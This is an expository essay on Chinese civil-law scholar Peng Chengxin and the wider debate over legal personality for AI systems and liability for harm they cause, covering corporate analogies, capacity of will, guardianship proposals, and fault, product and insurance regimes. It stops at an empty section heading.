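# Peng Chengxin on AI, civil law and the legal personhood of AI

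## Peng Chengxin's career and the civil-law ideas behind his work

Peng Chengxin (彭诚信) is a Chinese scholar of civil law and a professor at the KoGuan School of Law, Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Civil law governs relations between private parties, including who owns what, which promises bind, who pays for an injury, and how far people can keep others away from their bodies, names and private lives. Peng, who writes in Chinese, applies civil law to newer questions, such as whether an AI system could hold rights and owe duties, who is liable when digital technology does harm, and what, if anything, a company owns once it has collected information about millions of people.

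### Career and main works

Peng comes from Jiaxiang in Shandong province. He earned all three of his law degrees at Jilin University, completing his doctorate in 2002, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford in 2003–2004, according to his Shanghai Jiao Tong University faculty page, *Peng Chengxin*.

Jilin University is in Changchun, where a national meeting in June 1988 marked a turning point in Chinese legal thought, according to Huang Tao's (2018) history of Chinese rights theory, *走向個體化的權利時代*. Younger scholars, supported by some of their elders, called for law to become "a study of rights". They thought that a legal theory built on class struggle could not cope with a changing China, and wanted to base it on rights and duties instead. In Huang's account, the new theory centred on the autonomous individual. Peng took his first degree in Changchun in 1994. This does not make him a member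 of the school, but as a law student there in the early 1990s he would almost certainly have encountered the question of who holds rights and why.

By 2020 Peng was vice-dean of the law school in Shanghai and head of its civil and commercial law discipline, according to the author note in *论数据、信息与隐私的权利层次与体系建构* (2020), which he wrote with Yang Siyi. The notes to his 2023 and 2026 articles describe him only as a professor. He listed his fields as the principles of civil law, property law, and "data and artificial intelligence" in 2020, and as basic civil-law theory and digital law in January 2026.

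Four articles show how Peng's work on data developed. In early 2020 he published *数据利用的根本矛盾何以消除* ("How can the fundamental contradiction in the use of data be removed?") in the journal *探索与争鸣*. His article with Yang, a graduate of the same law school, followed within months and builds on the first. The joint article sorts privacy, personal information and data into layers, with a different right for each. In *论个人信息权与传统人格权的实质性区分*, Peng (2023) argued that the right in personal information differs in substance from older rights such as privacy. Peng (2026) discussed the legal governance of digital ethics in general in *论数字伦理的法律之治*. He has also proposed criteria for deciding whether an AI system should have legal personality.

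The grants behind these articles show how long the interest has lasted. The 2020 article with Yang had money from a major project of China's national social science fund, on personal data protection and the system of data rights in the age of big data. The 2023 article came out of a Shanghai scheme for distinguished professors, the Eastern Scholar programme. For the 2026 article Peng acknowledged two further national grants and one from Shanghai. (An acknowledgement shows who paid for the work. It does not show who led the project.)

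### Who can hold rights

A legal subject is anyone or anything that can hold rights and bear duties under the law, and legal personality is the status of being one. A legal object is something a subject holds a right over, such as a field, a song or a piece of information. Traditional civil law keeps subjects separate from the objects they own. Under present Chinese law, an AI system is an object, no matter how intelligently it behaves.

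China's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, recognises three kinds of legal subject. The first is natural persons, or human beings, who all have an equal capacity to hold rights from birth until death. The Code treats the ability to act in law as a separate matter. A child under eight needs a guardian to make contracts on their behalf, but can inherit a house on the day they are born. The argument that an AI should be able to contract because it can negotiate therefore relies on ability, which Chinese law does not require for a human being to be a legal subject.

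Legal persons are the second kind. They include companies, but also foundations, public institutions and state organs. The way a company gets its personality is worth following step by step, since nearly every proposal to make AI a legal subject borrows from it:

- The founders give the company a name, a governing structure, an address and property of its own.
- They register it, and it comes into existence on the date the authorities issue its business licence.
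- From then on it owns things, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. A human being, the legal representative, does the acting, and the law treats those acts as the company's.
- It answers for its debts with all of its own assets. Shareholders normally lose what they agreed to put in and no more.

The law treats a company as a person because doing so is useful, without claiming that the company thinks, feels or otherwise resembles a human being. Lawyers call this fictional personality. It relies mainly on a separate fund that creditors can reach and a rule that treats human acts as the company's acts. An AI system could have such a fund. Shi Guanbin (2019) suggested this in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, with compulsory insurance money taking the place of a company's registered capital. The rule about acts is harder to apply to AI. People discuss AI personality because AI systems do things that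 no particular human decided on, and in those cases there may be no human act for the law to attribute to the system.

Unincorporated organisations, the third kind, include partnerships and sole-proprietor businesses. They too act in their own names, but if their assets run out, their founders or investors are personally liable for the remaining debts, without limit unless another statute provides otherwise. Chinese law therefore has more than one degree of legal personality, and a legislature could let an entity act, sue and be sued in its own name without shielding the people behind it from liability. People tend to overlook this option when they debate personhood as a yes-or-no question.

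The list of legal subjects has also grown over time. *论机器人的法律人格* (2018), an article on the legal personality of robots, starts from that growth in its abstract. It states that robots are not subjects under current law, but that nothing in legal technique prevents a legislature from making them so. This is correct, but a legislature could use the same technique to make a river or a temple a subject, so an argument for robot personhood still has to explain why the legislature should grant it.

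Chinese theorists had asked that question before AI became a topic. In 2009 *法学研究*, a leading law journal, ran a symposium on the legal and moral roots of rights, and its editors asked whether only humans can hold rights or whether animals or nature might too. *权利的道德基础与现代权利理论的困境* (Xue Jun, 2009), one of the contributions, contrasts two ideas of what a right is. In the classical idea, which Xue finds in Justinian's *Institutes*, a right is the share due to someone given their virtue, ability and place in society. In the modern idea, individuals come into conflict as they pursue their own interests, and the law protects some of those interests by force when the individual claims them. Software would therefore need interests of its own to hold rights in the modern sense, and it is very contestable that it has any, though easy to accept that a dog does. In the classical sense, it might be enough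 for software to have a position in the social order that entitles it to a share.

### What rights are over, and why their type matters

Theorists gave legal objects much less attention than legal subjects. Fang Xinjun (2010), in *权利客体的概念及层次*, calls the topic a forgotten corner of the civil-law tradition and traces its revival to a dispute over section 90 of the German Civil Code, under which only corporeal objects are "things". If things are only one kind of object, theorists have to work out what the other kinds are. Fang sorts the objects of rights into levels. On the first level, a right is over something material, such as a machine, or something ideal, such as an invention. When the holder puts that right to use, further rights arise, and their object is normally the first right itself. For example, a bank that takes a patent as security holds a right over the patent, which is itself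 a right over the invention.

Data does not fit this scheme easily. When a shop analyses its customers' purchases, it is unclear whether the object is the files, the information in them, or some right that the customers already had. Peng and Yang follow the order of reasoning implied by Fang's theory, in which the object is the foundation of the right. They first settle what kind of object privacy, information and data each are, then ask what right goes with each. Peng reasons the same way in 2023, when he derives the character of the personal information right from how algorithms identify people. The method is tidy, but if the description of the object is wrong or goes out of date, the right derived from it loses its basis.

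The resulting right is a personality right, a property right or a mixture of the two, and the mixed cases are the difficult ones. A personality right protects a person's dignity and freedom. The Civil Code lists life, body, health, name, likeness, reputation, honour and privacy, among others, and bars people from giving up such rights, transferring them or leaving them to their heirs. A property right protects something with economic value, and its holder can usually sell it. Peng and Yang point out that the type of right determines the remedy. It also determines what other people may do. For example, they can buy a database from a willing owner but can't buy another person's privacy.

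Personality rights and property rights have never been completely separate. An actor can license her face for an advertisement and earn money from it, though she cannot sell the right in her own likeness. Having a right to something also does not mean having absolute control over it. Peng and Yang point out that the owner of a private garden cannot stop passers-by from enjoying the sight of it, and that the owner of a heritage building has less freedom to alter it than other building owners have. They use these examples to argue that a personality right in personal information need not block all use of that information by others.

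### From subjects and rights to AI and data

AI and data both challenge the legal division between persons and things. The law treats an AI system as a thing, but AI has begun to do what only persons used to do, such as driving, diagnosing and bargaining. Personal information starts out as part of a person and ends up as goods in a market. Both therefore matter to a lawyer interested in who counts as a legal subject. Peng and Yang also link the two on practical grounds, because AI cannot develop without data, so the rules on who may use data also govern what AI can become.

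Other civil lawyers were moving in the same direction. In *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, Wang Liming (2018) listed personality rights, the protection of data as property, intellectual property, and liability for harm as the parts of civil law that AI unsettles. The Civil Code was still in draft, and Wang wanted its drafters to respond to the technology while leaving room for it to grow. Peng's subjects overlap heavily with Wang's list, but he is more distinctive in how firmly he separates personality from property. In the 2026 article he treats the two as incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one converts into the other, and holds that the ethics of a digital society still rests on natural human beings. Although Peng is a theorist of AI personality, these views offer little support for machine rights.

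### Western books on AI and law in Chinese

Chinese lawyers could also draw on foreign arguments, including those in *Robots Are People Too* by John Frank Weaver, a Boston attorney who works on AI law, according to New America's *John Frank Weaver*. The American publisher Praeger released the book in 2013 with a subtitle about how Siri, the Google Car and AI "will force us to change our laws", according to getAbstract's *Robots Are People Too*. Two Chinese versions appeared in 2018. Zheng Zhifeng's version, published by 元照 (Angle), is titled *机器人也是人* ("robots are people too"). Shanghai People's Publishing House published a translation by Liu Hai'an, Xu Tieying and Xiang Qin with the title rephrased as a question, *机器人是人吗?* ("are robots people?").

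Peng's part in the Shanghai edition is unconfirmed. Zheng published a chapter of the book as a journal article, *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, and its bibliographic note to Weaver (2019) lists the three translators but no series editor. Even if Peng edited the translation, that would not mean he endorsed it, so Weaver's conclusions should not count as evidence of Peng's.

The chapter presented Chinese readers with some awkward cases. In one, two self-driving cars are travelling side by side at a reasonable speed when a deer runs out. The first car swerves to avoid the deer, the second swerves to avoid the first and hits a tree, and a passenger breaks an arm. Both cars took the safest course open to them. Neither had a defect, and the passengers had no reason to be watching the road. Liability law is based on a person acting wrongly or a product failing, and neither happened here.

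Weaver also argues that whether a human should have to supervise a machine depends on what the machine is for. In his view, people buy a self-driving car mainly for convenience, to read or sleep on the way, so a duty to watch it would defeat the purpose. A hospital uses a robot surgeon to operate better than a human could, so the doctor in charge must keep watching. The distinction is useful but rough, because many people would buy the car for its safety, and Weaver has to argue that this is not their main reason.

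For cases like the deer, he proposes giving the AI system legal personality, with insurance or a reserve fund to pay the victims. Yet when he discusses deliberate harm, he calls robots mere tools and blames the programmer for a robot built to hurt people. The two positions are consistent only if personality is fictional in the company-law sense, a way to attach a debt to a fund. Whether Chinese civil law should accept that device for AI is a separate question, because its code has a closed list of legal subjects. Weaver does not face that constraint, since he argues from American accident law.

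## Whether an AI system can be a legal subject

China's closed list of legal subjects does not include AI systems, so Chinese lawyers debate whether the legislature should add them, and on what grounds. Peng and Chen Jidong contributed to this debate in 2019 with *论人工智能体法律人格的考量要素* ("Factors to weigh in the legal personality of AI agents"), published in the journal *当代法学*. An AI agent (人工智能体) here means an AI system considered as a possible legal subject. The title suggests that the article weighs several factors rather than applying a single test. What those factors are, and what kind of personality would follow from them, is unconfirmed, as is the argument of Peng's shorter 2018 piece, *人工智能的法律主体地位* ("The legal-subject status of AI"). Other scholars' criteria are better documented, but they can't be assumed to match his.

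Peng and Chen had already worked together on a Chinese edition of essays on robot law collected by Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr, published in Shanghai in 2018. Peng was chief editor, and Chen headed the team of translators. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022), who propose their own scheme for AI personality in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, cite Peng only as chief editor of this book.

### The 2017 plan and the "electronic person"

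The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a development plan for new-generation AI on 20 July 2017. It called for work to "clarify AI legal subjects and related rights, duties and responsibilities", as quoted in Guo Shaofei (2018), *“电子人”法律主体论* ("The electronic person as a legal subject"). The Chinese phrase for "AI legal subjects", 人工智能法律主体, can mean either AI systems that are themselves legal subjects or the legal subjects responsible for AI systems. Guo takes the plan as an invitation to define a new kind of legal subject, but the officials who wrote it may only have wanted to clarify which human being could be sued.

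Guo argues that AI no longer fits the category of object, because an object is something that people control. An ordinary machine repeats the steps that somebody set for it. In Guo's view, even a weak AI system makes some judgments and decisions of its own within the limits of its program, and a system with human-level intelligence would not be under human control at all. Guo therefore proposes a new subject, the "electronic person", alongside natural and legal persons. This category excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading systems because they only follow fixed procedures.

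The argument that an AI system is a legal subject because people do not fully control it is weak. People do not fully control a dog either, but the law treats the dog as an object and holds its keeper responsible. An AI system's autonomy is a good reason to rethink who is responsible for what it does, but autonomy alone does not justify letting it own a house. Guo also argues that existing legal subjects rest on an underlying entity, abilities and morality, and that electronic persons have all three.

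Guo also points to foreign precedents:

- In November 2010 Paro, a furry Japanese robot seal that keeps old people company, received a household registration, with its inventor entered as its father.
- In February 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that its self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law.
- In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended studying a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.
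- In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with 62 simulated facial expressions.

Guo admits that such cases are few and that some are only proposals, but they are even weaker evidence for AI legal personhood than that suggests. The American letter was a reply to Google's question about how vehicle safety standards apply to a car with no human driver, and being a "driver" for that purpose does not let software own anything. The European Parliament only asked for an option to be explored. Paro's registration does not show that Paro can make a contract.

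### Sun Zhanli's stages

Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, thinks the right answer will change as the technology does. Sun counted ten positions in the debate by early 2018, and several of them disagree about the facts more than about the law. Wu Handong, for example, held that a robot under the control of human beings or their organisations does not yet qualify as an independent subject, which leaves open the possibility that a robot outside their control could. Hao Tiechuan rejected that possibility by comparing AI to the Monkey King in *Journey to the West*, who leaps enormous distances but never leaves the palm of the Buddha, who stands for humanity. But Guo denies that AI must stay within human control, so the comparison is not an argument against Guo without evidence that it must.

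Sun would require a robot to have autonomous awareness and the ability to express an intention before the law grants it personality. Early AI has neither in the relevant sense, so the law should keep treating it as a tool. In the middle stage, where humans no longer fully control the system, it might hold particular interests such as copyright, though the benefit would in effect pass to the public. If strong AI arrives, the legislature may have to grant it fictional personality or something close.

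The middle stage is based on the case of Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. In May 2017 a publisher brought out a book of Xiaoice's poems, priced at nearly 50 yuan. Microsoft had also posted its poems online under 27 pen names, and readers did not notice that the poets were not human. Sun observes that Microsoft, the publisher and the public all regarded Xiaoice as the author, but that it could not be the author in law because it has no legal personality. Making Xiaoice the copyright holder would bring the law into line with this view, but it is hard to see what else it would do. If the poems are to belong to the public anyway, the legislature can provide that nobody has copyright in them, without making Xiaoice a rights holder.

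The final stage would be difficult to apply, because a legislature waiting for autonomous awareness would need to recognise it, and there is no agreed test. Sun also suggests that how humanlike robots become may influence or even decide whether they get legal personality. This is plausible as a prediction about politics, but as a criterion it would favour a robot with a humanlike face over a more capable program without one.

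### Legal qualification and the capacity of will

Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, gives the most careful argument against. It draws on Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, for whom a "person" in law is shorthand for a bundle of rights and duties. Since those rights and duties concern behaviour, Feng reasons, whoever bears them must be able to respond to them. A legal subject therefore has to meet two conditions:

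- It must in fact have a capacity of will. The holder of a right has to know of it and choose whether to use it, and the bearer of a duty has to foresee the consequences of a breach and adjust its conduct.
- It must have a legal qualification to hold rights and bear duties, which the law grants for reasons of policy.

The first condition is necessary but not sufficient for the second. Slaves had all the will the law could require, but slave-owning societies still denied them the qualification.

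Feng then compares robots with animals. A chimpanzee that is hit for snatching another's banana learns that it *cannot* do this, but not that it *ought not* to. Human beings live among facts of a different kind, where the same signature can marry a couple, transfer a house or guarantee that a statement is true. Feng thinks that robots, like chimpanzees, can learn regularities and consequences but have no grasp of "ought", so both fail the first condition.

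This was easier to believe in 2019. A current language model can explain the difference between being able to take a banana and being entitled to it, and can apply the distinction to a new case. Feng could reply that the model produces the explanation without understanding it. That may be right, but then behaviour no longer shows who has a capacity of will, and Feng needs another way to tell.

Newborn babies are the harder problem, because they cannot know their rights or adjust their conduct, yet Chinese law makes them legal subjects at birth. The likely answer, that somebody else supplies the will, is in Feng's account of companies, which compares a company's organs to the representative who acts for a person without capacity. But if that is enough for a baby and a company, an AI system's lack of will is no longer decisive, and it is unclear why a human could not represent it too. Feng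 answers that a robot acts on its own "will" and has no human agent, so the law attributes the robot's acts to people, not people's acts to the robot. This accurately describes present law, but it does not show that a legislature could not appoint a representative.

The policy half of the argument is stronger. Feng maintains that legal personality, including that of companies, exists to serve human interests, and that separate liability for robots would let people avoid their own. Similarly, a dog's owner could set aside a small sum as the dog's "property" and tell the person it bit that no more money was available.

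Yang Lixin, a civil lawyer at Renmin University, reaches a similar conclusion on biological grounds. In *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, Yang and Fanaei (2023) examine the physiological elements of the human body and find that robots lack the biological elements of real personhood. This would prevent the law from treating a robot as a natural person, but it doesn't rule out fictional personality, which companies have without any physiology.

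### Liu Yanhong's charge of false problems

Liu Yanhong, a criminal law scholar at Southeast University, thought much of the debate a waste of time. Liu (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in AI legal studies"), reports that Chinese criminal-law writing on AI grew rapidly from 2017 and suspects that the government's plan prompted it. Her first complaint is that scholars confuse automation with autonomy. Many begin with the so-called first robot killing, the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, but that robot was factory equipment running its automatic routine. Others discuss thefts from cash machines as an AI problem, though China has had cash machines since 1987.

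She is harsher about Sophia, whose citizenship she calls a joint publicity stunt by a state, a company and the media. She considers the question of legal personality that scholars drew from it a false one. She then argues that supporters of legal personality for AI face a dilemma. Existing law can deal with weak AI, while nobody knows when strong AI will arrive, and a species more intelligent than humans may not accept rules written for it by today's lawyers.

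Liu's unanswered questions are a stronger objection than her mockery. She asks whether an AI system that holds copyright in what it writes could sue a developer who takes the work, and which of the many kinds of program would qualify. She also asks whether a developer would need the system's consent to edit its code, and whether anyone could still own the system. Liu argues that rights and duties must belong to the same holder, and that proposals for AI personality provide isolated rights and insurance policies without creating such a holder.

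The part of the critique that depends on the state of technology is out of date. Its objections were fair for factory robots and cash machines, but *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024), which argues for AI personality, starts from generative AI with emergent powers of reasoning and understanding. Liu's dilemma leaves out systems that are well short of superintelligence but still do things nobody specifically decided on, and the practical questions now arise with these systems. Advocates of AI personality still need to answer her questions about consent, ownership and who sues.

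### What a company has and an AI system lacks

The company is the best precedent for AI personality. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018) drew on it early in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, proposing a fictional personality for AI, with a registration system modelled on that for legal persons, to settle who owns what AI produces and who is liable for the harm it does. How far the precedent applies depends on which features of a company an AI system has.

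Feng argues that a company's rights and duties are ultimately the collective rights and duties of the people who belong to it, while a robot's could not be, because people make robots but are not parts of them. The history supports this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) traces fictional personhood to the need to let groups of humans act as a single person for a common purpose. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) also finds that the usual artificial persons are aggregations of human actors, but adds that some legal systems have given personhood to non-human entities. China itself recognises foundations as legal persons, although they consist of donated property and have no members. The lack of members is therefore a weaker objection to AI personhood than Feng supposes.

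The people who act for a company, such as its legal representative, are its organs. Foundations also have organs, even though they have no members. Liu finds human beings behind corporate crime too, since the offence expresses a decision by the firm's leaders and the firm cannot form a will apart from them. Supporters of AI personality, however, have in mind a machine that forms its own will outside human control. Wang and Wang support AI personality but refuse to class AI systems as legal persons, partly because a company acts through particular people following set procedures, while an AI system acts through its algorithms.

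A legislature could fill this gap by appointing a human to act for the AI system. Legal personality would then cover what the human does in the system's name, but the system's own unplanned acts, which started the debate, would still need a rule. Alternatively, the legislature could treat whatever the system does as the system's own act. That would cover the unplanned acts, but it goes beyond company law, which gives every artificial person humans to run it.

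An AI system starts with no assets, but its owner could supply a fund, as founders do for a company, so this is not a difference in principle between an AI system and a company.

A legal subject needs a stable identity. A company keeps its registered name and articles when its staff change, but an AI program can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may soon replace it. A registrar would have to decide whether the legal subject is the model, each copy or each machine it is installed on. Proposals to register AI systems cannot work without an answer to this.

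A simpler objection to the analogy is that anyone who wants a separate fund and limited liability for an AI business can already set up an ordinary company to own the system. Zheng Ge, one of the sceptics in Sun's survey, concluded that a robot's legal personality is superfluous because humans bear the final responsibility under any scheme. Legal personality would add something to an ordinary company only if the system could act with no human organ behind it, and companies are not a precedent for that.

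### Fictional personality and limited capacity

Supporters have responded with narrower proposals. Wang and Wang's "technical person" (技术人) would come into existence on registration and could take part in property dealings, such as selling goods, but not in family-law matters such as marriage or adoption. Its legal personality would resemble that of an unincorporated organisation, with the owner or manager liable for any shortfall. They concede that an AI system has no interests of its own and that everything it acquires ends up with its owner or manager. This makes the proposal easier to accept but also less of a claim about AI, since the technical person is a legal device for the people who use it.

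*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* defends fictional personality for AI on openly human-centred grounds. It treats the system of legal subjects as a construction extended by analogy from human beings to protect human interests. AI may be included, within limits, if that improves efficiency and order, and under rules on how its personality begins and ends, who supervises it, what property it has, who is liable and how to prevent harm. The proposal for a supervisor partly answers the objection about organs. Shi Guanbin took a similar view of the grounds in 2019, leaving the decision to a weighing of human benefits. Shi saw no theoretical bar to AI personality, but no pressing need for it as long as existing law could solve the problems.

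The 2024 article on generative AI proposes treating an AI system like a child, as a person of limited civil capacity with a human guardian. In Chinese law this category includes children of eight and over, who can make small purchases suited to their age but need a guardian's agreement for larger transactions. Under a similar rule, an office AI system might be allowed to reorder paper but need a human to approve a lease. This is a sensible way to sort transactions, and it gives the system the human representative that Feng said it lacked.

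Guardianship fits AI systems poorly because a guardian must act in the ward's best interests, and the law limits a child's capacity largely to protect the child. The owner of an AI system limits its powers to protect the owner and the public, and may delete it when a better one comes out. If the guardian owes the system real care, someone has to determine what is good for it. Otherwise, the proposal keeps the word "guardian" but drops the main duty. A child is also already a legal subject when the question of capacity comes up, whereas the article proposes to make AI one by legal fiction. The limited capacity therefore depends on the case for the fiction and cannot replace it.

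Another article from 2024, *有限理性存在者* ("Bounded rational beings"), looks for a basis in the system itself. It argues that a robot able to reason about what would have happened had things gone differently could count as a rights-holder, at one of several levels set by human dignity and legal need. Feng had rejected such halfway positions, arguing that an entity either is a subject or is not, and that only the number of its rights can vary. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a level that carries even one enforceable right makes the robot a subject in Feng's terms. The real dispute is about which right should come first and why.

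### Peng's human basis for digital ethics

Peng's January 2026 article approaches these questions through ethics. In its abstract, Peng (2026) argues that online and offline society share the same basic values, and that the ethical risks of digital life come from failing to respect people's equality and freedom. As part of that argument, he bases digital ethics on natural human beings. He also gives law the task of cultivating the human capacity for good. When technology threatens someone's interests, he says, those who develop or use the algorithm must disclose it and explain its possible effects. The abstract does not assign rights or duties to AI systems.

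This statement cannot be read as a change of mind, because Peng's 2019 criteria are unconfirmed. Nor does it rule out legal personality for AI. Companies hold rights although no one thinks that ethics rests on companies, and Peng could consistently accept a fictional personality for AI if it served human beings. The statement fits badly with the idea that AI could deserve personality for its own sake because it is aware or can reason. *From Slaves to Synths?* distinguishes instrumental from inherent personality, and the 2026 article leaves room for the instrumental kind. If Peng's 2019 factors include intelligence or autonomy, his later view suggests that neither would be enough without some benefit to people.

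## Who answers for harm caused by AI

Little can be confirmed about Peng's views on compensation for AI harm, and what there is comes from articles about other subjects. One clue is in Shi Guanbin's one-sentence summary of Peng's 2019 article with Chen Jidong on AI personality. According to Shi, Peng and Chen ask whether an AI system has property and whether it has a capacity of will, meaning that it can create new algorithms or escape its existing ones. They also add a formal condition such as registration. Shi gives no reason for the property condition, but an obvious one is that a legal subject with no property cannot pay for the harm it does.

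The other clue is that Peng (2023) confines the personal information right to disputes in which somebody used algorithms. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, an organisation that mishandles personal information has to prove that it was not at fault. If courts applied Peng's limit to that rule as well, a patient whose paper file a nurse had passed around would have to prove the hospital's fault. That extension is an inference, and Peng may not intend it.

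### "Doing good" and "trustworthy" means

In the abstract of his 2026 article, Peng proposes that legislation should include "doing good" (向善) among its aims and that the means of applying digital technology should be "trustworthy" (可信). In his account, a duty to disclose and explain algorithms makes the means trustworthy. He also holds that digital ethics cannot take effect without the support of legal institutions, so he seems to want legal duties and not just appeals to conscience.

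In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) argues for a dedicated AI law whose central purpose is to build trust, as a way of reconciling efficiency, safety and innovation. Peng instead treats trustworthiness as a requirement on the means and doing good as the aim.

Such an aim would help courts interpret a statute, but an injured person could not sue a manufacturer merely because its robot had failed to do good. The duty to disclose and explain, however, is specific enough to breach. It also goes further than the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people ask for an explanation when an automated decision based on their information significantly affects them.

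Peng's abstract attaches no civil consequence to a breach of the duty to disclose, but Chinese medical law suggests one. Under the Civil Code, doctors must explain an operation's risks and the alternatives, and the hospital pays compensation if failing to do so causes harm. A court could similarly treat an AI developer's failure to disclose as the wrongful act. The victim would still have to show that disclosure would have prevented the injury, which is hard if nobody would have acted differently.

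The Code also presumes a hospital to be at fault if it hides or destroys the patient's records. A similar rule for algorithms would help victims more, because a developer that refused to explain its system would have to prove it had been careful.

Disclosure could also help the defendant. In *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, Zhang Xinbao (2024) proposes that generative AI providers accused of harming people's interests in their personal information should be able to plead regulatory compliance as evidence that they were not at fault. If courts extended that defence to physical injury, a manufacturer could disclose a danger, leave it unfixed and claim to have done its duty. Peng's duty of disclosure would therefore need a separate duty of safety.

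### The law in force

For most AI harm, Chinese courts apply general liability rules:

- **Fault liability.** Under article 1165 of the Civil Code, whoever harms another person's rights or interests through fault has to pay. The victim normally proves the fault, the harm and the causal link.
- **Presumed fault.** Where a statute provides for it, the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault. Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law does this for organisations that process personal information.
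- **Product liability.** A manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every care. The victim proves the defect, the harm and the causal link, and may sue the seller instead.

Zhu explains in *Distinctions Between Property Damages and Moral Damages for Personal Information Rights Infringement* that Article 69 also governs how courts calculate property damages. For AI systems that generate false information about people, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) combines the two kinds of fault rule in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*. Fault is presumed if the claim is against a processor of personal information, and otherwise the victim must prove it. Zhu regards causation as especially hard to prove.

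Chinese courts have decided personality-right disputes over an AI companion, an AI-generated voice and a face swap. Xu Wei (2025) cites these cases in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* and argues for modest awards against generative AI providers, on the grounds that a provider is merely negligent when its system generates the content and that the harm often does not spread far beyond the conversation. Limited spread may justify a modest award for a false statement in a chat window, but it does not make a physical injury, such as a broken hip, any less serious.

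China was still preparing a general AI law in June 2026, when Sun Xiaoxia (2026) reported in *中國人工智能立法* that the country had committed to more legislative research and to drafting. Sun would keep liability mainly with developers, deployers and users, because legal responsibility depends on judgement and control, and AI systems are better at acting than at judging. Sun would consider limited legal personality for highly autonomous systems only as a way to allocate risk.

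### A care robot under fault liability

Suppose a hospital uses an autonomous robot to move patients. While lifting an elderly man, the robot predicts that he is about to slip, changes its grip and drops him. He breaks a hip, and his medical costs and other losses come to 500,000 yuan. The nurse on duty had followed the instructions, and the program ran as designed.

To win under fault liability, the patient has to identify a party who was at fault, and that party pays. The hospital might have ignored earlier near-misses, or the manufacturer might have tested the robot on too few frail people. Wang Liming warned in 2018 that identifying that party could be difficult, because several parties may have developed the program together. He would still hold a robot's creator or manager responsible, not the robot.

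In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu Hong (2026) defends fault as the general rule because it lets a court examine what each party did. Wu does not think that calling an activity "high-risk" justifies making people pay when they are not at fault. Sun disagrees about medicine and driving, and calls for strict liability and real-time monitoring where lives are at stake.

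Wu also opposes extending presumed fault widely. To help victims prove their claims, Wu would combine transparency duties with procedural rules that make defendants disclose evidence. Peng's duty to disclose and explain would be most useful here, though Peng does not connect it to Wu's scheme. If the manufacturer had to explain how the robot decides to change its grip, the patient's lawyer would know which test results to ask for.

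Even if the nurse had made a mistake, that would not automatically remove or reduce the provider's liability. Wu makes an exception for non-commercial, fully open-source AI. If the hospital had built its robot on such software, the patient could not recover damages from the software's developers.

If everyone was careful, no one is liable for fault. The patient then normally bears the 500,000 yuan loss himself, because the Civil Code lets courts divide a loss between faultless parties only where the law provides for it. Even if the law does not compensate every misfortune, as a defender of the rule could argue, the hospital and the manufacturer chose to use or sell the robot and can spread the cost over many patients or sales, which the patient cannot do.

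### The robot as a defective product

Under product liability, the manufacturer pays. If the robot is a medical device, the patient may also claim from the hospital, which can recover the money from the manufacturer. The patient does not need to show that anyone was careless, but he has to show that the robot was defective, which in Chinese law broadly means unreasonably dangerous. His fall does not prove a defect, and he might have to show that a safer rule for changing grip was available.

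Weaver illustrates the difficulty with an American case. In 2005 a surgical team in Pennsylvania was using a da Vinci robot to remove Roland Mracek's prostate when the machine displayed error messages and could not be restarted. The team finished the operation with other equipment. Mracek later suffered bleeding and severe groin pain, and sued the manufacturer. The court wanted an expert to explain the alleged defect, but rejected a doctor who had performed many robotic operations because he had not been shown to have enough technical knowledge, and Mracek lost. Weaver points out that the manufacturer had no real competitor, so there were few independent engineers to ask.

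Ning and Li (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, treat AI as a product, but would add its designers to those liable without fault and require the defendant, rather than the claimant, to prove that the design was not defective. The care-robot manufacturer would then have to justify its grip rule. This is a good answer to Mracek's problem, since the manufacturer has the design records and the engineers.

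Peng's disclosure duty could help here too, though again he does not make the connection. If the manufacturer knew that the robot misjudged patients with tremors and failed to warn the hospital, the missing warning could itself count as a defect. The manufacturer also could not escape liability by selling the robot as a toy companion. Weaver argues that a product must be safe for any use its maker can reasonably foresee, however the maker advertises it.

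A product liability claim still fails if the robot was as safe as it could reasonably be and the man fell anyway. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, or if the science of the time could not have revealed it. These defences are hard to apply to robots whose behaviour changes with software updates.

### The robot as its own debtor

Weaver's proposal to make the AI system itself liable would cover an accident like this one, in which no one was at fault and the machine had no defect. Each machine would have its own insurance policy, or the industry would share a reserve fund. As with workers' compensation, the victim would have to prove only that they were injured and that the AI caused it, and would accept a lower sum in return. Owners and makers would pay for the scheme through premiums or a charge on sales, but would know their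 costs in advance.

Under Shi's scheme of compulsory insurance, the owner would hold the robot's earnings, and victims could also draw on them once the insurance had paid. If the policy covers 200,000 yuan and the robot has earned 50,000, the patient receives 250,000, which leaves half his loss uncompensated.

If the insurer refuses to renew the policy after a claim, the robot may no longer take part in civil dealings. An owner who uses it anyway is jointly liable for all the consequences. This is a sensible deterrent, but oddly, the patient could recover the full 500,000 yuan from a solvent hospital that let the insurance lapse, and only half if the hospital had kept the robot insured.

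The more basic problem is that victims can be compensated without making the robot a legal person. A statute could order an insurer or a fund to pay anyone injured by a care robot. Wang Liming recommended compulsory insurance for driverless cars but refused to make robots legal subjects, and Shi accepts that product liability or special insurance could deal with accidents involving such cars. Peng and Chen's property condition, as Shi reports it, would keep a robot with no property from becoming a debtor, but it does not establish that a robot should be a debtor at all, or how much property would be enough.

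### Feng Jue on splitting the assets

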